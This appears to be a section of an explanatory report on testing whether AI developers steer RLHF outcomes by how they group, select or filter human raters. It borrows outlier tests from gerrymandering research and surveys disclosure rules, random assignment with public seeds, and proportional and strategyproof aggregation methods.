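A test with few false alarms may still miss most manipulations. To measure its power, the probability that it flags a real manipulation, researchers have to create biased maps on purpose and count how many the test catches. Clark and colleagues did this for North Carolina's 13 congressional districts. The test caught nearly all the biased maps or almost none, depending on how they measured bias.

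### Trying the test on biased maps

Clark and colleagues made the maps with two search methods, both of which use ReCom to redraw two neighboring districts at each step. Hill climbing accepts every change that makes the map more favorable to the chosen party. It accepts a change that makes the map less favorable with probability exp(β × change), where the change is negative and a larger β makes acceptance less likely. If it never accepted a less favorable map, the search could get stuck at a map that no single change improves.

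The other method, short bursts, takes a few random steps with no preference for either party, picks the most biased map from that burst, and starts the next burst there. Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020), in *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*, introduced the method to search for maps of Louisiana's House of Representatives with as many majority-minority districts as possible. Short bursts of almost any length did better than walks that favored such districts at every step.

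In North Carolina, short bursts and hill climbing both found maps with an efficiency gap of about 25%, three times the usual warning level of 8%. For maps favoring Democrats, short bursts took about 11,000 steps to reach that gap and hill climbing took 21,000. Using votes from the 2016 presidential election, hill climbing also found a map with 11 safe Republican seats and another with eight safe Democratic seats.

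Clark and colleagues then drew 100 maps at random from each biased run and applied the (ε, α)-outlier test, taking 32 walks of 200,000 steps from each map. At their main settings, the test flagged a map only if it was among the most extreme 0.1% on at least 16 of the 32 walks.

| Measure of bias | Definition | Biased maps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | Difference in how the map treats the two parties, averaged over all vote shares | 98% |
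| Efficiency gap | Difference in the parties' wasted votes | 76% |
| Mean–median difference | Median minus mean vote share across districts | 62% |
| Safe seats | Districts that a party is very unlikely to lose | 10% |
| Partisan bias | Seats beyond half that a party would win with half the vote | 0.5% |

The test flagged 2% of unbiased maps when it used the efficiency gap and none when it used the other measures. But when it used partisan bias, it caught a tenth as many biased maps as flagging one map in 20 at random would have.

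Real audits would probably catch fewer manipulated maps. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are much more biased than real gerrymanders. They also tested each map with the same measure that the search had tried to increase, as if the auditor knew what the mapmaker wanted. Cannon and colleagues were confident that a neutral ensemble would expose extreme maps made by a search like theirs, but these results show that detection depends on the measure and the test.

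Clark and colleagues also conclude that walks of about 248 steps would work as well as walks of 200,000. That can't be right, because power had already fallen at 1,000 steps, the shortest length they tried. They counted steps in thousands when they fitted the curve behind this estimate, so the correct figure may be 248,000.

### Why coarse measures fail

Clark and colleagues suggest that the test did so badly with safe seats and partisan bias because these measures can take only a few values. Their program counts a map as an outlier on a walk only if more than 99.9% of the maps visited have a strictly lower score. On a walk of 200,000 steps, 200 ties are enough to keep a map from being counted as an outlier. A walk that moves one precinct at a time can easily visit that many maps with the same number of safe seats, so even the most biased map in the state could pass.

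The efficiency gap seems to be an exception. Under the short formula, 2V − S − ½, it changes only when a party gains or loses a seat, because the statewide vote is fixed. Its power of 76% suggests that the program instead counted wasted votes district by district. Turnout differs between districts, so moving almost any precinct would then change the value slightly and break the ties.

Seat counts work better when the random maps differ more from each other. In *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024) used ReCom to generate 20,000 neutral maps for each of 18 legislative maps in six states. Seat counts flagged the same enacted maps as the efficiency gap and two other measures. Ratliff and colleagues did not measure power, but their result suggests that seat counts performed poorly in Clark and colleagues' test largely because of its small steps.

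Random shuffles of raters change the whole grouping at each draw, so a count of flipped labels should work better than safe seats did. Ties would still reduce the test's power. Suppose a developer's grouping flips three labels in the developer's favor, 8% of random groupings also flip exactly three, and 2% flip more. The p-value includes the ties, so it is 10%. The auditor could decide in advance to break ties by the average reward gap, which would put the p-value between 2% and 10%.

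### Bias within the normal range

A developer who knows what the auditor will measure can adjust the result just enough to pass. Ratliff and colleagues showed how easily this works against fixed limits. They used a search method called short bursts to win as many seats as possible for one party while keeping a measure of bias within a set range. In Texas, which had 36 congressional seats at the time, a search with no limit found a map with 34 Republican seats. Keeping the efficiency gap within 8% reduced this to 30, but the same limit on the mean–median difference left it at 34. For Pennsylvania's lower house, they found a map that met the limits on all four measures they studied and still gave Democrats 98 of 203 seats, as many as any of their searches had found. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) gives thousands of examples in which related measures indicated the wrong party as the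 gerrymanderer.

An ensemble needs no fixed limit, but it can't correct for a poor measure. In Ratliff and colleagues' ensembles, the mean–median difference flagged three maps that nobody had called gerrymanders and missed the Pennsylvania congressional map that the state's highest court struck down. Chikina and colleagues had flagged that map with the same measure. Both results may be correct, because Chikina and colleagues' test compares a map with close variants of itself, while an ensemble made with ReCom covers a much wider range of maps. The choice of votes may also have contributed to the difference.

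Even a small bias in how raters are grouped can matter. Suppose the lead of response A over response B varies between random groupings with a standard deviation of 0.05. A developer who picks a grouping 1.5 standard deviations above the average gets a p-value of about 7% and passes the test. The extra lead is only 0.075, but it roughly doubles the odds of the model producing A over B if the developer then pushes hard towards high scores, with β equal to 10.

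An auditor can't detect this steering from one grouping, but if the developer does the same for four releases, with a new grouping each time, the combined p-value is about 0.1%.

### What counts as a normal grouping

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allen v. Milligan* (2023) concerned a claim that Alabama's congressional map diluted Black votes. A dissenting justice asked, "Diluted relative to what benchmark?" Alabama had proposed a benchmark based on millions of computer-drawn maps that ignored race. The majority criticized the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Allen v. Milligan*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The US Supreme Court Upholds the Voting Rights Act, and Election Science* objects that ignoring race is not the same as being neutral towards it.

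Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition*, estimated how much the benchmark matters. After *Louisiana v. Callais*, they built a national ensemble that ignored the Voting Rights Act's earlier requirements and compared it with one that followed them. Nationwide, the new ensemble averaged about 1.9 fewer districts in which minority voters could usually elect their preferred candidate. Black voters did worse in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, while gains in states such as Michigan and California offset part of the loss. An Alabama map could therefore look ordinary against one ensemble and unusual against the other, even though both ignore party.

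Technical settings also affect the baseline. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that their sampler becomes much less efficient when ρ, which controls compactness, is below about 0.7 or above 1.3. Researchers may therefore avoid baselines that are legally reasonable but hard to compute. When there are few enough maps to list them all, researchers can check a sampler against the full list. *A retrospective analysis of Montana's 2020 congressional redistricting map* (2024) compares four ensembles with such a list and focuses on the one that matched it best.

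Shuffling raters avoids most of these technical problems, but the auditor still has to decide which groupings to permit. In the earlier example with five groups of five raters, nine supporters out of 25 win in 0.49% of random groupings. Suppose the developer instead uses three groups of one and two groups of 11. If the auditor keeps those sizes when shuffling, the nine supporters win in 5.2% of random groupings, just above the 5% threshold, so the test doesn't flag the result. The unequal sizes make a minority win more likely by chance, so a developer can hide a manipulation by choosing the group sizes.

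The auditor can run the test with and without a disputed rule and report both results. If the grouping is an outlier only when the rule is left out, the developer has to justify the rule.

### The auditor's own choices

An auditor who wants to find an outlier also has many ways to look for one. Duchin and Spencer (2021), in *Models, Race, and the Law*, examined a study by Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos. That study counted 46 of the 150 Texas House districts as offering minority voters a real opportunity to elect their preferred candidates. The count depended on a statistical estimate of how each racial group votes. Duchin and Spencer changed four settings in that estimate and got counts ranging from 34 to 51 for the same map.

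Chen and Stephanopoulos argued that any quirk of their method would affect the real map and the simulated ones alike, but Duchin and Spencer showed that a change of settings could alter the real map's count while leaving the simulated ensemble unchanged. Similarly, in an audit of raters, a small reward model may be inaccurate on one unusual grouping but accurate on most random ones, so using the same procedure for all of them doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel out.

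An auditor with two options for each of four settings has 16 possible analyses and could report only the most damaging one. *Projective Averages for Summarizing Redistricting Ensembles* (McCartan, 2024) proposes a statistical correction for analysts who compare many parts of a map at once. An auditor of raters could correct for choosing among analyses by comparing the actual grouping's most extreme result with the most extreme result of each random grouping, as for a developer who looked at many slices. This works only if the auditor includes every analysis they tried.

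### Random walks that get stuck

A third party can question the random maps themselves. According to *A Uniformly Random Solution to Algorithmic Redistricting* (2024), Markov chains that would eventually give every map the same probability mix too slowly for practical use. ReCom usually mixes quickly in practice, but Gold (2026) proved in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* that the reversible version of ReCom can get stuck.

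ReCom can redraw two merged districts only if its random tree can be cut into two nearly equal parts. Gold designed a map with three districts in which both possible mergers produce the same shape, with two large areas joined by a corridor two squares wide and a third area attached to the middle of the corridor. None of the three areas is big enough to form a district, even with the whole corridor added, so an equal division has to run lengthwise along one half of the corridor, with a different district on each side. This is possible only if the tree crosses between the two sides at most once in that half, and a random tree in a long corridor nearly always crosses more often.

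If each half of the corridor is 200 squares long, at most about one step in 98,000 changes the map. At 400 squares, at most one step in 13 billion does. Gold does not settle whether such maps are rare, and notes that at least one other sampler would not get stuck on this map.

The tests that do not require mixing remain valid on such a map but lose their power. If the walk never leaves the starting map, every comparison is a tie and the test cannot flag that map.

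Shuffling raters freely avoids this problem because each shuffle starts afresh. The problem can return if strict rules force the auditor to use a random walk. Suppose every group must have exactly the same total workload, and no two raters have judged the same number of items. Swapping any two raters from different groups would break the rule, so a walk that only swaps pairs never moves, and the p-value is 1 whatever the developer did. Exchanging several raters at once may solve this, but the auditor should still check how far the walk has moved before relying on its result.

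### Bias that regrouping leaves in place

Regrouping can only reveal bias in how the developer sorted the raters. Suppose 25 of 100 raters are fake accounts that always choose response A, and 40% of the 75 genuine raters prefer A. Response A then has 55 supporters and wins the pooled vote. Random groupings contain the same fake accounts, so A will usually win the group vote too, and the actual grouping won't stand out.

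The test can also miss bias in the question itself. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that small changes in wording can substantially change people's answers. For example, asking whether most people would find a response offensive is different from asking whether the system should be able to produce it. If every rater saw the same loaded question, shuffling their answers cannot show how they would have answered a fairer one. The developer could find out by giving two versions of the question to random halves of the raters.

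A developer's choice of raters can remove disagreement before an auditor sees any data. According to Coyne, OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75% of the time. An auditor can compare such a selection with random ones only if the developer collected and kept the judgments of the people it rejected.

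### Outliers with innocent explanations

Some outliers are false alarms. Suppose developers steer 20 of 1,000 groupings, and an auditor tests them all with a power of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test flags 12 of the steered groupings and 49 of the other 980, so only about one in five flagged groupings was steered. With a stricter threshold of 0.1%, the test would flag about one unsteered grouping. Even if power fell to 30%, six of the seven flagged groupings would be steered.

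Even when chance is an unlikely explanation for an outlier, the developer may have had a good reason for the grouping. Few people who draw maps or sort raters do so at random, and *Implementing partisan symmetry* points out that ensemble analysis doesn't assume they do. McWhorter and DeFord treat an extreme value as evidence about the mapmaker's intentions. This is reasonable if the ensemble reflects every legitimate aim, but much less so if it leaves one out.

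Suppose five of 25 raters speak a minority language, and the developer gives them a group of their own so that their views win at least one group. Randomly shuffling the raters into five groups of five would put all five speakers together about once in 10,600 tries. A test that measures how concentrated these speakers are would flag the grouping as an extreme outlier, even though the developer openly intended to protect them.

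Random groupings are not necessarily fairer. They give the five raters a majority in some group only 19% of the time. Duchin and Spencer argue similarly that random electoral boundaries put minorities at a structural disadvantage, so the median of an ensemble of random maps is not an ideal that every map should match. Chen and Stephanopoulos found that most of the state house maps they studied "overrepresent" minority voters compared with maps drawn without regard to race. Duchin and Spencer object that using that word makes a statistical baseline into a standard of fairness.

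Expertise can also produce an outlier. If a developer puts the doctors in one group to judge medical answers, that group may agree far more than a random group would, because its members can recognize a wrong dosage. To test for bias that expertise does not explain, the auditor should shuffle only among raters with similar qualifications.

Accepting every stated reason would make the test easy to defeat. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes a similar problem after *Callais*. Challengers now have to show that race rather than politics determined a district's lines, and they lose if either could explain them. The court said computer-drawn maps would support an inference of racial motive if, for example, the state's own algorithm produced majority-minority districts and the state rejected them without a valid reason. Justice Kagan replied in her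 dissent that a state can defend itself simply by announcing a partisan gerrymander.

In the earlier example of English- and French-speaking raters, the language rule raised the p-value from 0.49% to 20%. The rule may have been necessary, or the developer may have chosen it because of its effect. Records of when the developer chose the rule and which alternatives it tried would be better evidence of intent than a more precise p-value.

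### Why the developer asks raters

An auditor can't judge whether a grouping is neutral without knowing what the raters were supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three models. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

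Coyne recommends different models for different questions. He does not discuss random regrouping, but his distinctions imply different comparisons:

| Question for raters | Recommended model | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Should the system sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | Raters who match the designers' judgments equally well |
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about facts | Raters with similar medical knowledge |
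| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community views | Random samples of the community |
| Should the system take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | Random, representative panels of the public |

Suppose a company removes every rater who often disagrees with its designers, and the remaining pool is an extreme outlier compared with random samples of the public. Under the extension model, this is the intended result of the selection. Under the authority model, it is a serious fault, because the raters' authority depends on being representative and independent of the designers. If the raters are providing evidence about facts, judging the selection requires knowing whether the removed raters were less accurate or merely disagreed with the designers.

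The model also affects how a developer should combine the answers. A majority label may be enough when raters are trying to identify one correct answer, but Coyne argues that when they represent a community's views, the developer should record what share of them holds each view. In that case, a vote of groups that discards those shares would be the wrong rule even if the developer's grouping looked ordinary among random ones.

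Companies do not always make the raters' role clear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, which fits the extension model. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, and that fits the evidence model better. Coyne argues that vague instructions leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. An auditor would then have no single correct baseline.

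Coyne also warns that a company may claim to rely on independent experts or representatives of the public while selecting raters who share its views. This could make the company seem less responsible for the system's behavior than it is. If its pool is an outlier compared with random panels of the public, that is evidence against a claim to represent the public, whatever the company intended. This does not apply to a company that openly asks raters to apply its own policy, because it has not made that claim.

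## Disclosure, advance commitment and rules that leave less to steer

An outside auditor can check a company's claim to represent the public only if the company keeps the necessary records and lets the auditor see them. As of late 2026, the main disclosure laws do not require this, and the best-known companies publish far less than an auditor would need. Developers can also make an audit less necessary by giving up control over the grouping, or by combining judgments in a way that leaves less to gain from controlling it.

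### What an auditor needs to see

| Record | Use in the test |
|---|---|
| Every judgment, with a pseudonym for the rater | The auditor can move all of a rater's judgments together |
| Each rater's group and annotation pool | This is the actual grouping to compare with random ones |
| Rules for excluding raters, and the excluded judgments | The auditor can check whether filtering changed the result |
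| The eligible raters, including those the developer never used | The auditor can draw other pools that the developer could have chosen |
| The code that combines the judgments, with its settings | The auditor can recompute the target under every grouping |

Some research datasets come close to the disclosure an auditor needs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) estimates the separate preferences of 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset, which is possible only because the dataset links judgments to raters. But according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, typical datasets reduce several people's votes to one majority label. Without the individual votes, an auditor cannot regroup the raters.

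*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 transparency indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, although the two years are not fully comparable because the index changed many indicators and added companies. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Several indicators would help an auditor, such as whether a company discloses its instructions to data workers, releases its training code, or gives a third party direct access to its data. None specifically covers how a company groups its raters or settles their disagreements.

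A developer could comply fully with the European Union's rules on disclosing training data without saying how many raters it used. The rules require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, but human-labeled data falls under "other sources", where the developer ticks yes or no and adds a short description. The template does not require the exact mix of data, and the Commission deliberately protected details of how companies curate it. The notice set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

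California's training-data law, AB 2013, has had a similar result. The law firm Goodwin reports in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic named no specific datasets in their filings and mentioned human evaluators only as a general category. Another law firm, Davis+Gilbert, notes that the law contains no specific penalty.

### The privacy cost

Companies have a legitimate privacy reason to withhold rater-level data. Even under a pseudonym, a long record of someone's judgments on religion, politics or health can reveal a lot about them, and background details can identify them. NVIDIA's collection has about 83 raters per country or region on average. If a release also gave each rater's gender, one of five age bands and one of three education levels, the average combination within a country or region would contain fewer than three people, and many raters would be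 the only person in theirs.

An auditor can run the test without most of these details. To shuffle raters within languages, the auditor has to know which raters share a language but not which language it is, so the developer can replace each language's name with an arbitrary code. If the rule only counts or averages labels, the auditor doesn't need the text of the prompts either.

The developer could also run the auditor's program on its own servers and release only the results. Outsiders would then have to trust that the developer used the real records. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the records when it collects them. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the data but changes if anyone alters it. Outsiders could use it to detect later changes, but not records that were false from the start.

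### Random assignment with a public seed

Medical researchers have long assigned patients to treatments at random and registered their plans before a trial begins. Developers could do the same with raters, though this is a proposal. Random assignment would take three steps:

1. The developer fixes the list of eligible raters, the rules for permitted groupings, and the program that will draw one. It publishes the rules, the program and a hash of the list.
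2. It names a future public random number, such as the result of a particular lottery draw, as the seed. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same grouping.
3. After the lottery draw, it runs the program once and uses the result. An auditor with the list can repeat the calculation.

The developer must not choose the seed, because it could try many and keep the one whose grouping it liked best. Even the right to reject a few draws would let it influence the result. In the earlier example of 25 raters in five groups of five, twelve supporters win in 35% of random groupings, but they would win 73% of the time if a developer who favoured them could discard two unwelcome draws.

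Random assignment also makes the null hypothesis, that every permitted grouping was equally likely, true by design, so the auditor no longer has to assume that raters are exchangeable. If the rules permit G groupings, a random draw using a public seed gives each a probability of 1/G. The draw does not depend on the raters' judgments, so this holds even if people who signed up in the same week tend to agree.

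If people are assigned to groups before they judge, the assignment must also not affect how they answer. If one group gets different instructions, its judgments depend on the grouping, and an outlier may reflect the instructions. If the assignment has no such effect, an outlier after a properly conducted draw is due to chance. One draw in 20 will be among the most extreme 5%, and a developer can reduce the damage by requiring balanced groups in advance.

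### Registering choices in advance

A random draw suits groupings that serve no particular purpose, such as batches of work. It would defeat the purpose of groupings meant to give a minority its own voice or to bring experts together. For those groupings, the developer can deposit a dated plan with an independent registry before anyone sees the judgments. The plan would list the groups and their weights, the exclusion rules, the evaluation slices and the test statistic.

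Registration prevents the developer from picking favorable results after the fact, such as the best of 20 slices. The developer can still change its plans if it reports both versions. For example, a leaderboard that redefines a category and applies the new definition to old votes, as Arena did in 2025, would publish the ranking under each definition.

A developer may be able to predict the judgments, however. Raters often work on several projects, and their past answers suggest how they will vote in the next one. A developer could use those answers to design a favorable grouping and register it on time. An auditor should therefore compare even a registered grouping with random ones.

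### Answers in proportion to support

In standard training with no penalty to restrain it, a model learns to produce A every time even if only 51% of raters prefer A to B. A developer who shifts the pool from 49% to 51% support for A can therefore reverse the model's behavior.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, under which the model would produce A 51% of the time. The same shift in the pool would then change its behavior by only two percentage points.

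With three or more responses, pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many raters rank each one first. The method therefore uses an upper limit on each response's share of first choices. This limit, u, is the response's lowest vote share against any single rival. Everyone who ranks a response first votes for it against every rival, so its share of first choices cannot exceed u. The model produces each response with probability equal to its u divided by the sum of all u values.

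Suppose the raters have these rankings:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | A | C |
| 20% | C | B | A |

A's lowest share is 45%, B's is 55% and C's is 20%, which add up to 120%, so the model produces A 37.5% of the time, B 46% and C 17%. Standard training without a penalty would always produce B, which has the highest average win rate. The method guarantees each response at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the u values, which for A is 45% / 1.2, or 37.5%.

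The method also limits what raters can gain by lying. If A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B's lowest share drops to 35% and the model produces A 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that if a share w of raters have the same favorite, they cannot make the model produce it more than (w + 1)/2 of the time by misreporting their other preferences. A tighter limit, u / (u + 1 − w), also holds. For A's supporters the limits are 72.5% and 45%, so no other lie could gain them more.

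Regrouping the raters has no effect because the method uses only pooled vote shares. But the developer still chooses the pool and the responses. Suppose it adds a near-copy of A, and raters split evenly between the two versions. Each version then has a lowest share of 45%, and together they make up about 55% of the model's answers, up from 37.5% for A alone, even though no rater's opinion has changed.

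Proportionality also makes the chosen responses somewhat less popular. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee it and also always choose a response that beats every other head to head. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, their method's choices beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But every movie got at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some people's favorites no chance. That tradeoff may be reasonable for matters of taste, but not for questions with a correct answer. If 20% of raters prefer the wrong dosage of a medicine, a model should not recommend it 20% of the time.

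### Several reward models without predefined groups

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes replacing the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should carry 70% of the weight. A set that meets this standard for every pair is pairwise calibrated. The developer needs only the vote shares, so there are no predefined groups to redraw.

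The paper proves that an ensemble can keep the average squared error below ε with a number of reward models that grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares. The researchers therefore add reward models one at a time and train each on the remaining error.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models often matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. That is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a split vote, such as a 70% share. The ensemble's advantage is that each of its reward models can be used to train a separate language model with its own consistent point of view.

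That makes it expensive, since the developer has to train and run several language models. It also needs several raters for every pair. The developer still has some choices, because different ensembles can fit the same votes. Suppose raters split evenly between a strict and a lenient answer about drugs, and do the same on gambling. One ensemble could have a model that is strict on both subjects and another that is lenient on both. A second ensemble could have one model that is strict only about drugs and another that is strict only about gambling. Both ensembles match the votes perfectly, but they offer users different options.

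The developer may also remove reward models that disagree with raters unusually often. The paper's theorem limits how much this can harm calibration, but only loosely. If the developer removes models that disagree about three times as often as the best possible one, the removed models could carry as much as half the weight under the theorem. This resembles filtering out dissenting raters, so the developer should register the cutoff in advance.

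### Protection against dishonest raters

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

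Complete protection against manipulation can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is 4% with 25 raters. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem that leaves little besides rules that always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

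They therefore propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of a response, then takes the median weight across raters. If five raters want weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and the rater who wants 5 cannot raise it by claiming to want 50. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favorable plausible medians.

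Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying. This guarantee assumes that raters' satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. It also requires a lot of data. One part of the possible loss in average satisfaction grows in proportion to the number of raters, so keeping that part constant when the number of raters doubles requires about four times as many comparisons from each.

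None of this restrains the developer. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population, so a biased pool of raters will produce a biased median. The median must also be taken over all the raters at once, because regrouping them can change a median of group medians.

### Measuring each rater's effect

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed another kind of audit, which measures how each rater's participation affects everyone else. They first estimate the weight each rater gives to each feature of a response. They then calculate the model's impact, a list of numbers for how strongly its choices favor each feature across the prompts it will face. A rater's welfare is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by the matching impact. Random choices would give a welfare of zero. For example, a rater who gives brevity a weight of 2 and formality a weight of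 −1 has a welfare of −0.1 under a model with impacts of 0.1 and 0.3.

To measure how a rater or group of raters affects everyone else's welfare, the auditor refits the model without them and calculates the change. A related formula estimates the effect of giving one rater's answer to one prompt slightly more weight. Under standard pooled training, these effects cancel out on average, but individual ones can be large. A developer could use them to identify which answers to reweight to raise average welfare.

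Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that it matters a great deal who labels which prompts. If the training prompts match those the model will face, a model trained on pooled comparisons gives people the same welfare as a lottery that picks one of the raters assigned to each prompt and follows that rater's choice. A developer who controls the assignments can therefore steer the model towards any set of preferences that, on every prompt, falls between those of the two most extreme raters. Assigning raters to prompts at random removes this control, because every prompt then has the same expected mix of raters.

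In the Community Alignment data, pooled training left some raters worse off than random choices would have, and so did a model that maximized average welfare. A developer can set a minimum level of welfare and give extra weight to anyone who would fall below it, but this lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of raters. Some of the apparent harm may be estimation error, since the researchers estimated 15 weights per person from as few as 20 comparisons. The estimates also illustrate the privacy problem, because each person's weights are a profile of their preferences.

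Removing raters and regrouping them detect different problems, as three simple votes show:

| Vote | Effect of removing raters | Effect of random regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 25 raters win a vote of groups, with three supporters in each of three groups | Removing any one supporter ends the win | The nine win in only 0.49% of groupings |
| Thirteen of 25 raters win a pooled vote | Removing any one supporter produces a tie | None |
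| Response A wins a pooled vote of 100 raters, 55 to 45, with the help of 25 fake accounts | Removing one account changes nothing, but removing all 25 makes A lose, 30 to 45 | None |

In the first two votes, every supporter is decisive, so an auditor who only removed raters could not tell a manipulated grouping from an honest close vote, but random regrouping distinguishes the two. In the third vote, removing the 25 fake accounts together shows that they decided the result, but the auditor needs a reason to suspect them, such as a shared sign-up date or nearly identical answers.
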